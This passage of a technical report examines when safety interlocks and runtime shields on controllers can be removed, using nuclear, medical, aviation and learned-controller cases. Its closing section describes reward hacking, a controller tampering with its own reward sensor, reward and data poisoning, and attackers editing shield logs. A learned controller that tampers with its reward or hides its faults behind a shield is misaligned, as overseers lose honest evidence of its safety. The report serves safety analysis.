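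The second argument was about consequences and depends much less on the probabilities. Researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory had recalculated the accident with better models. The limit was 280 calories of heat per gram of fuel. A rod dropped at close to zero power produced less than about 130 with no error in the rod pattern, and less than 200 with the worst single error. The models left some doubt about how the cooling water would behave during such fast heating, so the staff relied on the more pessimistic versions. At 10% power and above, the heat stayed well below the limit even with significant errors, which justified the lower cutoff for the minimizer.

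The minimizer had also improved. When the NRC began requiring the rod sequence control system in new reactors, it also told older plants to stop routinely replacing the minimizer with a second operator. Plants then kept the minimizer working much more of the time, which showed that it could be reliable.

Removing the system also had practical benefits. At plants with the older version, the system added many hours of tedious steps to low-power operation. It also slowed emergency power reductions, including those needed if the reactor failed to shut down automatically. The NRC accepted these as good reasons for removal only because it had already concluded that operation without the system was safe.

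### The conditions, and what happened to them

The owners had proposed no limit on running without the minimizer, and the NRC added one. Each plant that wanted to remove the rod sequence control system had to rewrite its operating rules to minimise operation without the minimizer. It also had to review its procedures for using a second operator, to make sure the check was effective and truly independent. The NRC also recommended rod patterns that kept the maximum rod worth low.

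Browns Ferry, a three-reactor plant in Alabama, applied for the change in July 1992. Zeringue (1992), in *Rod Sequence Control System (RSCS) Deletion*, explained how the plant would meet the conditions. If the minimizer failed after operators had withdrawn the first 12 rods, they could continue the startup with a second qualified person checking each movement. If it was out of order before that point, they could start up this way only once per calendar year. Only the shift operations supervisor could order a bypass. The second person had to be a licensed operator or another technically qualified member of staff, a category the plant's procedures limited to nuclear engineers and shift technical advisers. If operators could not meet these terms below 10% power, they could move rods only to shut the reactor down.

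The application also shows how many other rules can depend on an interlock. Browns Ferry listed 14 changes to its rules and their explanatory notes, including some that had nothing to do with the order of the rods. For example, one routine test checked that a rod was following its drive whenever the reactor was above "the preset power level of the RSCS", so engineers had to define that point some other way. NRC's *Amendment to Facility Operating License* (1993) put the new rules into effect for the first reactor, nearly seven years after the owners' original request.

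Later rules allow more exceptions. NRC's *Control Rod Block Instrumentation* (2004) lets operators bypass the minimizer to correct a rod pattern that is already out of sequence. Operators who do this must treat the minimizer as broken and follow the restrictions that apply in that case. Masks can cause the same problem this exception addresses, because a rule that keeps a machine out of a bad state can also stop it from returning to a good one.

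In 2007 the NRC let plants use a quicker sequence for inserting rods during shutdown. Some rod worth minimizers, the interlocks that enforce the sequence, could not be reprogrammed for it, so operators had to bypass them. Each plant had to verify that no single mechanical or hydraulic failure could make a rod drop completely out of the core. Industry representatives called this a burden with no safety benefit, because the NRC had already approved the finding for all such reactors. The NRC kept the requirement because its own approval depended on the finding (*Notice of Availability of Model Safety Evaluation and Model License Amendment Request*, 2007).

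Browns Ferry's owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, has since proposed dropping one of the original conditions, the requirement for a working minimizer during startup. In *Modification of Browns Ferry Technical Specifications to Eliminate LCO 3.3.2.1 Actions* (2024), it argued that the change had very low safety significance. The 1975 study provides some support because it assumed no minimizer, but the 1987 approval relied on one and so cannot be used to justify the change. An operator who removes a shield because another protection remains should record that link, or somebody may later remove the other protection for the same reason.

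### The autoclosure interlock

The second case involved an interlock that itself caused accidents. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down. In a pressurized water reactor, the residual heat removal system carries that heat away by circulating the reactor's water through low-pressure pipes. During normal operation, the reactor's pressure is far too high for these pipes, so two valves in a row separate them from the reactor. If an operator forgot to close one valve before raising the pressure and the other then failed, the pipes could burst outside the containment building, and the reactor would lose cooling water through the break.

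The autoclosure interlock closed the valves when the pressure rose, typically at about 600 pounds per square inch. A separate *open-permissive* interlock prevented operators from opening them when the pressure was too high. *Residual Heat Removal System Autoclosure Interlock Removal Report* (Burns, Gerlowski and Malinchak, 1987) traces the autoclosure requirement to a push by regulators in the early 1970s. Westinghouse, which built many of these reactors, argued that relief valves could protect the pipes from pressure surges during cooling, but the regulator kept the requirement.

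The main argument against the interlock was its false closures. The relays closed a valve when they lost power, so an electrical fault could cut off cooling without any rise in pressure. US plants reported 130 losses of cooling between 1976 and 1983, and automatic closure of the valves caused 37 of them, more than any other category. Burns and colleagues attribute most of those closures to human error, often during testing or maintenance. NRC's *Issue 99* cites industry data on 27 closures up to 1981, only two of which followed a real rise in pressure. The other 25 amounted to about one false closure per plant every eight years. Operators reopened the valves immediately in all but one case, in which restoring cooling took two and a half hours.

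A false closure also cut the reactor off from the relief valves on the cooling pipes. If the pressure then rose, those valves could not relieve it, so a device meant to protect against high pressure could make a pressure surge worse.

Removing the interlock meant comparing the risk of losing cooling with the risk of a burst pipe. Sandia National Laboratories compared them for one plant design and found that the core was least likely to melt with no autoclosure interlock. Lost cooling was the largest contributor to the risk of melting when the interlock was in place, but without it a burst pipe contributed about as much as lost cooling, or more.

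NRC staff also considered repairing the interlock. They estimated that requiring two pressure channels to agree before a valve closed would reduce false closures from 0.12 to 0.018 per plant per year, but they had not calculated how much this would weaken the interlock's response to a real pressure rise. Making a shield less sensitive to reduce false interventions involves the same trade-off.

### What replaced it

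Burns and colleagues examined two replacements for the interlock at the Diablo Canyon plant in California. One was an alarm that would sound if the pressure rose while either valve was open. The other, which the NRC had suggested, was a single switch to close both valves. The switch would still have needed an alarm, and staff would have had to override the switch to test the valves one at a time. Adding the switch made no appreciable difference to safety, so they recommended the alarm alone.

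Westinghouse then extended the analysis to most of its other plants in report WCAP-11736, studying four reference plants in detail and grouping the rest by similarity. Thadani (1989), in *Acceptance for Referencing WCAP-11736 Rev. 0.0, Residual Heat Removal System Autoclosure Interlock*, accepted the report for the NRC but stated that the acceptance did not allow any plant to remove the interlock. Each plant still had to apply to remove it and check that its own design would not invalidate the results.

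Thadani attached five conditions:

- an alarm on each valve
- a valve-position signal that kept working when staff cut the valve's power
- revised operating procedures
- where feasible, cutting each valve's power before its leak test, so that it stayed in the tested position
- valve motors too weak to open the valve against full reactor pressure

The plants removed only the interlock function that could cut off cooling by mistake. They kept the open-permissive interlock, which prevented an operator from opening the valves at high pressure.

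The analyses for the four reference plants found that removing the interlock, which protects against burst pipes, and adding an alarm would together make a burst pipe less likely. Waterford 3 in Louisiana already had the alarm, so it helps to separate the two effects. *Issuance of Amendment No. 65 to Facility Operating License NPF-38* (Wigginton, 1991) reports no difference in the probability of this accident with and without the interlock. The plants differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that the alarm produced the improvement. At Waterford, the benefit of removing the interlock was more reliable cooling, with estimated unavailability falling from 0.05 to 0.03.

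The NRC found that better instruments, procedures and administrative controls would cut the estimated frequency of core damage from lost cooling tenfold, and that removing the interlock would add only a minor further reduction. It therefore recommended removal but did not require it.

Operating experience mattered more here than in the rod sequence case because plants had recorded dozens of false closures. Burst pipes were too rare to count, so the reactor engineers calculated their probability and did not treat their absence as proof that the interlock was unnecessary. An operator who wants to remove an action shield often has the same mixture of evidence.

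### What process-safety rules require

Staff at chemical plants and refineries regularly have to bypass protective devices to test and repair them. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's 1992 process safety management standard covers sites with large quantities of hazardous chemicals. It requires a hazard analysis of each process, updated at least every five years, and a written procedure for *management of change*. Before changing equipment, technology or procedures, a plant must set out the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety, any new operating instructions, how long the change will last and who must authorise it. The plant must also train affected workers before restarting the changed part of the process.

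The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", such as swapping a valve for another that meets the same design specification. A retrained controller can behave differently in any state, even though it reads the same sensors and commands the same valves. A plant would therefore be wise to treat each retraining as a change, not a replacement in kind, and repeat the safety review.

The international standard IEC 61511 has more specific rules for *safety instrumented systems*, which automatically detect a dangerous condition and bring the process to a safe state. A plant may keep running with part of such a system bypassed only if a hazard analysis has shown that compensating measures reduce the risk enough. The plant must also set a maximum time for the bypass and control who can authorise it. To remove part of the system permanently, the plant must reassess the hazards, assess how the removal affects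 the remaining safety functions, and get authorisation before work begins. Nuclear plants follow different rules, but Browns Ferry's second checker, once-a-year limit and supervisor's approval have the same purposes.

IEC 61511 also separates protection from ordinary control. A company may not claim that its ordinary control system reduces the risk of an accident by more than a factor of ten unless it builds that system to the safety standard. A learned controller is normally part of the ordinary system. If a plant relies on an interlock to reduce a risk a thousandfold, a learned controller cannot replace it, however good the controller's record, unless the controller meets the standard's requirements for safety equipment.

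### Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), shows what can happen when a manufacturer leaves out interlocks without first finding out what they had been preventing. The machine treated patients with either an electron beam or X-rays, which it produced by firing a far stronger electron beam at a metal target. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. If the machine fired the strong beam with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient could receive a massive overdose.

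The earlier Therac-20 radiation therapy machine had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent overdoses. AECL did not duplicate all of them in the Therac-25 and relied more on software, some of it carried over from older machines. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that six patients received massive overdoses from the Therac-25 between June 1985 and January 1987, and several died.

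Two of the accidents happened at a clinic in Tyler, Texas. If an operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry to electrons on the screen within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets, part of the software missed the correction. The fault became more likely as operators gained experience and typed faster. The clinic had treated more than 500 patients with the machine before the first accident. By the 3/*n* rule, that record could at best establish that the risk was below about 0.6% per patient.

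The Therac-20's software contained the same fault. A physicist at the University of Chicago had noticed that its fuses blew and its circuit breakers tripped whenever a new class of students began using it and entered treatments in unusual ways. After hearing about the Tyler accidents, he found that the students were triggering the fault. The hardware had prevented any overdose, so for years the fault had seemed only a nuisance. Each blown fuse was in effect an intervention by the hardware, but none would have appeared in a count of the Therac-20's accidents.

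AECL's 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25 left out software faults on the ground that testing had reduced them. It put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, with no apparent justification. The NRC's figure for the rod drop was even smaller, but the staff listed the faults it was based on, compared them with operating records, separately calculated the consequences of an accident, and kept the minimizer. Patients had much less protection if AECL's figure was wrong.

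Another Therac-25 fault led to an overdose in Yakima, Washington. During set-up, the software increased a counter on each pass and checked the turntable's position only if the counter was not zero. The counter could hold only 256 values, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass and the software skipped the check. An operator who pressed the "set" button at that moment could fire the beam with the turntable in the wrong position. Fixing the Tyler fault would have left this one in place, whereas an independent interlock on the turntable could have prevented both kinds of accident. AECL eventually corrected the software and added hardware protection.

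### Where learned controllers already run plants

Learned controllers now operate parts of some industrial plants, but in the best-known examples the plants kept their existing protections when they added the controller. In early 2022 the Japanese control-system maker Yokogawa used a controller trained by reinforcement learning to run a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days. It adjusted valves that staff had previously set by hand. The plant's owner, ENEOS Materials, formally adopted it in March 2023 after about a year of use. In late 2025 Yokogawa announced that the oil company Aramco had put several such controllers into service at its Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where they manage part of the gas treatment.

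Yokogawa reports savings in energy and labour from these projects. It has not presented the controllers as substitutes for interlocks or emergency shutdown systems, so the move from a controller on one distillation column to several cooperating controllers is not a precedent for removing a shield.

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a learned system that took over the cooling of several Google data centres. Every five minutes, the system reads thousands of sensors and chooses the settings that it predicts will use the least energy. Software checks these settings against limits written by the operators, and the local control system then checks them against its own. Operators can take back control at any time. Google deliberately kept the system within a narrower range than the equipment allowed, accepting smaller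 energy savings. These checks are a permanent shield with tight limits, which Google could later loosen without removing the shield.

### How far the nuclear cases apply to a learned controller

The strongest part of the rod sequence case was that an operator's mistake could not cause the accident alone. A rod also had to come loose, stick and fall, and those faults do not depend on the order in which the operator moves the rods. A docking craft has no such protection, because commanding too much thrust close to the target may be enough to cause a crash. Before applying the nuclear argument to a learned controller, its operator should list what else must go wrong after an unsafe action. If little else must go wrong, the controller has to be extremely reliable.

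The autoclosure case depended on equipment that engineers understood well. Valves and relays of the same type tend to fail in similar ways at many plants, so analysts could combine records from different sites. Neural networks do not wear out as valves do, and identical copies that always take the top-scoring action will all make the same mistake on the same input. Records from a hundred copies therefore reveal little about inputs that none of them has received.

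The operators who lost the rod sequence control system also had a written sequence to follow and knew that departing from it was an error. A controller trained under a mask may lack both the sequence and that knowledge. The NRC still wanted a second person to check the operators whenever the minimizer was out of service, and it insisted that the check be independent. A second copy of the same network would not be an independent check, but a separate alarm with its own sensor, like the ones the reactor owners fitted to their valves, would come closer.

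## How aviation lifts restrictions after qualification

Aviation has established ways of deciding when to remove a protection. Before anyone lifts a restriction, the aircraft and its pilots must pass a set of tests and analysis called qualification. Test crews fit some safety equipment only for dangerous test flights and remove it before the aircraft enters service. Regulators relax certain operating limits as an aircraft type and its airline build up a good record. Other protections stay for the life of the aircraft, however well it and its pilots did in qualification.

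### Spin-recovery parachutes

In a spin, a stalled aircraft falls while rotating, and moving the controls does not always stop it. Before test pilots deliberately spin a new design, engineers may attach a parachute to its tail. If the controls fail to stop the spin, the pilot deploys the parachute, whose drag slows the rotation and brings the nose down. The pilot then releases the parachute and flies on.

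Crews have to test the parachute before they rely on it, and the test is itself dangerous. The Flight Test Safety Database's *Recovery Chute Functional Test* describes a runway test that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) analysed. The crew accelerates to between 60 and 80 knots, cuts the power to idle, deploys the parachute and releases it once it has inflated. The FAA rates the test high-risk because the parachute could pull the aircraft off the runway. Precautions include using a heavy aircraft and testing only in a crosswind below five knots.

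The requirements for spin tests depended on the type of aircraft. Under the US rules for small aircraft that applied until 2017, an ordinary single-engine aircraft had to recover from a spin of one turn or three seconds, whichever took longer, within one more turn after the pilot began the recovery. An aerobatic aircraft had to recover from six turns within another turn and a half. The rules also required that no use of the controls, however clumsy, cause a spin the pilot could not stop, and recovery by parachute did not count.

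These tests give better evidence for removal than most shielded operation does, because the parachute does nothing until the pilot deploys it. The aircraft enters the dangerous state and recovers without it, so each successful recovery directly shows what will happen once the parachute is removed. A speed-limit shield on the docking craft, by contrast, keeps the controller out of such states. To get comparable evidence, engineers would need a shield that let the craft exceed the limit and braked only when a crash was otherwise certain.

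Even an unused parachute can affect the results slightly, since it adds weight at the tail and may disturb the airflow there. Engineers have to allow for this when they apply the results to the aircraft without it.

The need for a parachute also depends on how the crew will fly. NASA says the second of two X-29 research aircraft required one because it flew at higher angles of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) than the first. In service, an operating limit often provides some of the protection a parachute would. Many small aircraft that passed the one-turn test carry a notice forbidding intentional spins, because nobody has shown that they recover from longer ones.

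### Flying further from an airport

If one engine fails on a twin-engine airliner, the aircraft has to reach an airport on the other. According to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008), a twin needs special authorisation for any route that takes it more than 60 minutes from an adequate airport, measured at its single-engine cruising speed in still air. This authorisation, which airlines call ETOPS, has one part for the combination of aircraft and engine and another for the airline.

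For the aircraft and engine, the main evidence is how often engines have shut down in flight. For approval based on service experience, the FAA's *Appendix K* normally requires the world fleet to have accumulated 250,000 engine-hours. The fleet's shutdown rate, averaged over the past 12 months, must be no higher than 0.05 per 1,000 engine-hours for diversions of up to 120 minutes, 0.02 for up to 180 minutes and 0.01 beyond that. If the rate is between 0.02 and 0.05, the manufacturer can get the 120-minute approval only by listing corrective actions that would bring the rate down to 0.02.

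The lower shutdown rates required for longer diversions more than offset the added risk. Suppose a twin-engine aircraft makes an eight-hour flight, and each engine shuts down 0.02 times per 1,000 hours on average. The chance that one of the two shuts down is 2 × 8 × 0.00002, or 0.00032. The chance that the other then fails during a three-hour diversion is 0.00006. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is about 1.9 in 100 million. The table shows the same calculation for three limits.

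| Longest diversion | Highest permitted shutdown rate per 1,000 engine-hours | Chance of losing both engines on an eight-hour flight |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 8 in 100 million |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 1.9 in 100 million |
| 330 minutes | 0.01 | 0.9 in 100 million |

No regulator could measure the values in the last column directly, but single-engine shutdowns are common enough to count. A fleet with 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours has had five by the time it reaches 250,000 engine-hours. Five is a small sample, so the 95% upper limit on the fleet's true rate is about 0.042. A sound shield's interventions on a learned controller can be used in the same way, as recoverable events that are counted to put a limit on the rate of much worse ones.

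The calculation fails if one cause stops both engines. US airline rules therefore restrict maintenance on both engines during the same visit, because a mechanic could make the same mistake on both. If the airline cannot avoid such work, a different technician must work on the second engine, or a second qualified person must supervise directly.

The airline must then show that it can maintain the aircraft, train its crews and plan diversions. Boeing's *ETOPS* (2018) compares two ways of getting approval. With the in-service method, an airline starts with a limit of 75 or 90 minutes and gains about 12 months of operating experience before moving to a higher limit. With the accelerated method, it can start with up to 180 minutes, relying more on evidence gathered before service begins. Jordan's aviation regulator, CARC, asks airlines to apply three months before operations start under the in-service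 method and six months before under the accelerated one (*ETOPS Approval Process*). It normally requires at least 12 consecutive months of experience before it authorises 180 minutes.

The FAA grants authority beyond 180 minutes only to airlines that already hold 180-minute authority for the same combination of aircraft and engine. To go beyond 240 minutes, an airline must have held authority for 180 minutes or more for 24 consecutive months, including 12 months at 240 minutes. Regulators have repeatedly loosened the restriction but never removed it. The first flight under a 330-minute limit took place between Auckland and Buenos Aires in December 2015, 30 years after the FAA first allowed 120 minutes.

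The FAA may accept fewer hours if the manufacturer can point to compensating factors such as experience with another aircraft, but a significant part of the record must come from the aircraft the manufacturer wants approved. A developer who wants to count an earlier controller's record towards a retrained one could reasonably face the same condition.

CARC also caps the approved diversion time at 15 minutes less than the endurance of any time-limited system, however reliable the engines are. If the cargo hold's fire suppression lasts 195 minutes, for example, the airline may plan diversions of no more than 180 minutes.

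After approval, the airline must keep tracking its own engine shutdown rate. US rules require a full review of its operations if the 12-month rate exceeds 0.05 per 1,000 engine-hours for diversions of up to 120 minutes, 0.03 for up to 180 minutes in most areas, or 0.02 for longer ones. The review must look for common causes and systemic errors, and the airline has 30 days to report its findings and any corrective action to the FAA. If the problem remains, the FAA can restrict or withdraw the authorisation.

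Crossing the threshold does not end the approval automatically, which makes sense for small fleets. Five twin-engine aircraft that each fly 4,000 hours a year accumulate 40,000 engine-hours, so a single shutdown produces a rate of 0.025 per 1,000 engine-hours. That shutdown could be bad luck or the first sign of a fault, and the rate alone is not enough to tell which. An operator who has removed an action shield needs a similar threshold for opening an investigation. If a single unsafe action could destroy the machine, the operator should also restore the shield during the investigation, because the machine has no equivalent of a twin's second engine.

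### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which saved the unconscious student over Arizona, stays active on qualified aircraft with qualified pilots. Accident statistics support keeping it active. Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, recounts that the US Air Force had a working system in the early 1990s but halted the programme. In 2003 Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the earlier accident study had left out flying hours, so it could not give accident rates. Once he added them, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly to avoid the ground or were incapacitated, rather than because of combat or mechanical failure.

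AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the Air Force laboratory that helped develop the system (Auto GCAS), attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to flying a working aircraft into the ground, and estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these accidents. Better training would not remove the risk, because a pilot who has passed out cannot use it. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), an industry standard for runtime assurance, makes the same point by classing the pilot as the "unassured function" in its ground-collision example. A licence is some evidence that a pilot is reliable, but it does not cover every way a pilot can fail. Similarly, a learned controller that has passed its qualification tests can still receive an input unlike anything in them.

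Pilots accept permanent protection partly because it rarely gets in their way. In order of priority, the designers required the system to do no harm, not interfere with the pilot's work, and prevent collisions. Non-interference ranks above collision prevention because the system can't prevent collisions if pilots switch it off. Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 test flights without a failure. If those recoveries were independent, the 3/*n* rule puts the failure rate below about 0.2% per recovery.

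AFRL credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The system was added to the F-35 in 2019, and the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports that the F-16 version is still being expanded and upgraded. After years of success, the Air Force has extended the protection because each save is evidence that qualified pilots still need it.

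Pilots cannot always count on Auto GCAS, though. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that an F-16 in South Korea had a partial electrical failure 11 seconds after take-off and soon lost both Auto GCAS and its inertial navigation system. A permanent shield can also fail at the same time as the controller's sensors, so the controller still needs to be tested without the shield, even if the shield will stay in place.

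### Ariane 5

Engineers left a software protection out of the Ariane 5 rocket based on evidence that held for a different flight path. On its first flight, in June 1996, the rocket veered off course and broke up about 39 seconds after the ignition sequence began. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the accident to software taken almost unchanged from the earlier Ariane 4.

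The software ran in the units that measured the rocket's orientation and motion. One calculation converted a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. Engineers had identified seven variables that could overflow when converted and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload within 80% of its capacity, and because they judged that those values were either physically limited or well below the maximum.

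That judgement was sound for horizontal speed on Ariane 4, whose early flight path could not push the value over the limit. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast. The Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the unprotected variables, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification.

When the number overflowed, the backup unit shut down. The active unit, running identical software, shut down about 0.05 seconds later. The main computer then processed the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. The calculation that overflowed was useful only before lift-off, but the project had kept it running in flight to match Ariane 4's software.

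Along with the missing protection, the shutdown rule contributed to the failure. The specification required a unit to shut down after any error of this kind, which works for a random hardware fault when the backup is healthy but not for a design fault in both units. Testing could also have exposed the problem. The project had planned to include the real units in full-flight simulations, but in 1992 it decided to use software models instead, partly because the units would already have passed their own tests. After the accident, simulations with the real software and the actual trajectory reproduced the failure.

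The Ariane inquiry board recommended including trajectory data in specifications and tests, and thought every mission-critical device should come with a declaration of its limits of use. Someone who removes an action shield to save computing power has much the same motive as the Ariane engineers and should write a similar declaration. For the docking craft, it would list the starting distances, speeds, masses and thruster conditions that the evidence covers, so that anyone planning a different approach path knows to repeat the tests.

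### Standards and regulations for learned controllers

Neither the industry standard for runtime assurance nor the main regulatory guidance on machine learning provides a way to withdraw runtime assurance once a system has a good record. The industry standard, ASTM F3269, is mainly for drones. It applies to any "complex function" that was not developed using accepted aviation design practices, which can include a neural network. The designer must supply a component that checks incoming data, a safety monitor that continuously evaluates the aircraft's behaviour, at least one recovery function, and a switch between the recovery function and the controller.

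The system may operate only where the monitor can detect a problem and a recovery function can also deal with it. Suppose a monitor can detect a dangerous descent at any height above 100 feet, but the recovery manoeuvre needs 300 feet to pull up. The designer then has to restrict the system to flight above 300 feet.

ASTM presents runtime assurance as an alternative or an addition to *design-time assurance*, evidence from how engineers developed and checked a component. To fly without the monitor, an applicant would have to supply enough design-time evidence for the controller itself. Under F3269, a record of flights without interventions cannot replace that evidence. The standard does let designers upgrade a complex function such as the controller after certification with few changes to the approval. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020)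 explains that the learned component may still behave unexpectedly, and that the architecture keeps this from affecting safety.

When ASTM wrote the 2021 edition, no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial drones with such functions. In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued guidance on machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. The guidance covers models that stop learning before approval and leaves reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems for later. EASA opened a consultation on formal specifications in November 2025. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the FAA also separates models that stay fixed in service from those that keep learning, and it favours gaining experience with lower-risk uses first.

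EASA's 2020 roadmap named monitoring with a conventional backup as one way to reduce risk when engineers cannot fully explain a network. This leaves open whether a well-understood controller needs a monitor, but neither EASA's 2024 guidance nor the FAA's roadmap sets a threshold of past performance at which a developer could remove one.

### The X-62A

The best-known learned controllers to fly a full-size fighter flew with an older safety system still in place. The X-62A VISTA is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test flight control software. Its "safety trips", proven in the late 1990s, monitor more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot.

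The school upgraded the aircraft's computers in 2022 to run machine-learning models but did not change the safety trips. Bill Gray, its chief test pilot, called the new controllers "completely unproven robots". He said every test had still counted as low-risk, meaning no more dangerous than normal F-16 flying.

Edwards Air Force Base reports that the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. They began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes within 2,000 feet of a crewed F-16 at 1,200 miles an hour. No version of the software flew long enough to build a record that could have justified removing the trips.

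The protection also needs its own tests. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022), a hazard analysis for flying a neural network as a wingman, calls for testing the collision-avoidance and boundary protections with a scripted controller as well as with the network. A scripted controller can fly the aircraft straight at a boundary that a well-trained network might never approach. The plan also calls for a safety pilot who is ready to take over and enough space to recover if a test goes wrong.

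More recent work on the X-62A could eventually help a developer justify removing a shield. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) describes controllers that trained on billions of simulated missions, and new software that measures how closely their behaviour in flight matches the simulation. A close match would make simulated test results more credible, but only for the conditions in which the aircraft flew.

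Other researchers are trying to make the protection less disruptive so that pilots have less reason to want it off. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) built a filter that blends the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre instead of switching abruptly between them. Like some of the docking shields, the filter keeps simulating its backup to determine how much margin remains before a limit. With plenty of margin, the pilot's command passes through unchanged. As the margin shrinks, the backup gets a larger share. For example, if the pilot commands 7 g, the backup calls for 1 g and the backup's share is a quarter, the aircraft receives a command of 5.5 g.

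Singletary and colleagues tested the filter on the X-62A in 14 scenarios over five flights. The pilot tried to break limits on acceleration, altitude and position, and the filter kept the aircraft within them every time. A human was at the controls in all 14 scenarios, so the results don't show how a learned controller would behave with or without the filter.

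## Why tampering with the training signal weakens a clean test record

On/off tests, intervention counts and qualification flights all sample a controller's behavior, on the assumption that its mistakes are accidental and turn up in testing about as often as they will in service. That assumption no longer holds if somebody altered the rewards, penalties or recorded experience the controller learned from, because the mistakes may then appear only in conditions that person chooses.

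### How a training signal goes wrong

A training signal can be wrong even when nobody has tampered with it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes two overlapping cases. In the first, the reward is flawed, so the controller scores well by doing something its designers did not intend. In the second, the reward is reasonable, but a bug in the training environment lets the controller avoid the challenge. For example, a docking simulator that sometimes failed to register fast collisions would teach the controller to arrive fast.

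Safeguards can also corrupt the training signal. *The Fly That Stopped* (2026) describes a learned program that tests computer systems for weaknesses. Its rate limiter, which held back requests under pressure, returned an error that the reward calculation treated the same as a failure of the target. Training therefore taught the program to avoid targets that the limiter had protected. The intended remedy is to record a blocked request as a separate, neutral outcome. An action shield could cause the same problem if the training software logged the shield's interventions as thruster faults.

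An outsider who gains access to the training computer, the simulator or the stored data can also alter the signal deliberately. Routine checks may catch an accidental fault, but an attacker who knows those checks can try to avoid them.

Finally, a controller may influence its own reward by changing the program that calculates it or the information that program receives. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this from exploiting a flawed reward. For example, a craft whose reward depends on its range finder could learn to point the sensor at something closer than the target. Training can reinforce such tampering only if the controller can cause the change and the change raises its reward. A controller that only commands thrust, in a simulator that calculates the reward separately, usually can't cause such a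 change. The risk is greater for a machine that keeps learning in service, where its actions can affect the sensors used to calculate the reward. Everitt and colleagues thought the systems of their time were mostly incapable of serious tampering but expected the problem to become more common as capabilities grew.

*Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) summarises a 2017 proof that no learner can do well in general when the reward it observes may differ from the true one. The remedy identified in that work is richer data about how the reward was produced, such as a separate record of whether the craft docked.

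### Rewards, penalties and stored experience

Corrupted task rewards change what the controller tries to achieve. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) show in *When Can You Poison Rewards?* that how easily an attacker can exploit this depends on the task. They ask whether an attacker can steer a learner to a chosen behaviour while keeping the total change to the rewards growing more slowly than the number of training episodes. Suppose a single number sets the rewards for both braking and coasting, and braking always earns twice as much. An attacker who wants the craft to coast can make coasting look better only by also changing the reward for coasting itself, and would have to do so in every episode.

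Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues derive a test that exactly separates tasks vulnerable to poisoning from resistant ones when rewards and transitions between states follow a linear model. The test also predicted how hard it was to poison some more complex tasks, although they offer no guarantee for those. A task's resistance helps against an attacker with limited access, but someone who controls the whole simulator can change every episode.

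Corrupted intervention penalties are harder to notice, because the shield prevents the accidents that would reveal them. In the earlier docking example, 20 penalties of 0.01 each outweighed the extra 0.1 of reward from a fast approach. If 11 of those penalties are missing from the training data, the other nine subtract only 0.09 and the fast approach scores higher. Every task reward is still correct, and the craft still docks as long as the shield is on. SAILR's guarantee would also fail, because it depends on the training data including every intervention.

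Corruption can affect more of the stored experience than the reward. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025) tests a learning method against corrupted rewards, states, actions and transitions (records of which state followed which). Methods that reuse old records or copy an expert's recorded actions are the most exposed. *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods* (2021) reported that small, well-chosen changes to recorded data could make a machine unstable under a controller designed from that data, although instability is at least a visible failure.

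### How a shield hides the damage

Suppose the docking controller has learned, because penalties were missing from its training, to propose full thrust when the craft is already close to its speed limit. The shield substitutes a gentler command each time, and the craft docks. Anyone who looks only at the docking record would think the controller was well trained. The same thing can happen without tampering. Könighofer and colleagues could tell what their Snake controllers had learned only by also running them without the shield.

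*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) pointed out that a post-shield has to stay active after learning if training credits an unsafe proposed action with the reward that followed the shield's substitute. A programming error in the training records and a deliberate change to them could produce the same unsafe controller, so it may be impossible to tell the cause from the controller's behaviour.

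A good task score does not rule out the damage either. Pranger and Könighofer trained a controller without a shield to cross a grid with patches of lava, rewarding it for reaching the goal and penalising it for slipping into the lava. It earned a reasonable reward but still slipped into it throughout training.

The shield's log can reveal a controller that regularly proposes unsafe actions, but it is good evidence only if the attacker could not edit it. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, assume an attacker who has broken into the training computer and can change the records there. A shield log kept on that computer would be exposed to the same attacker.

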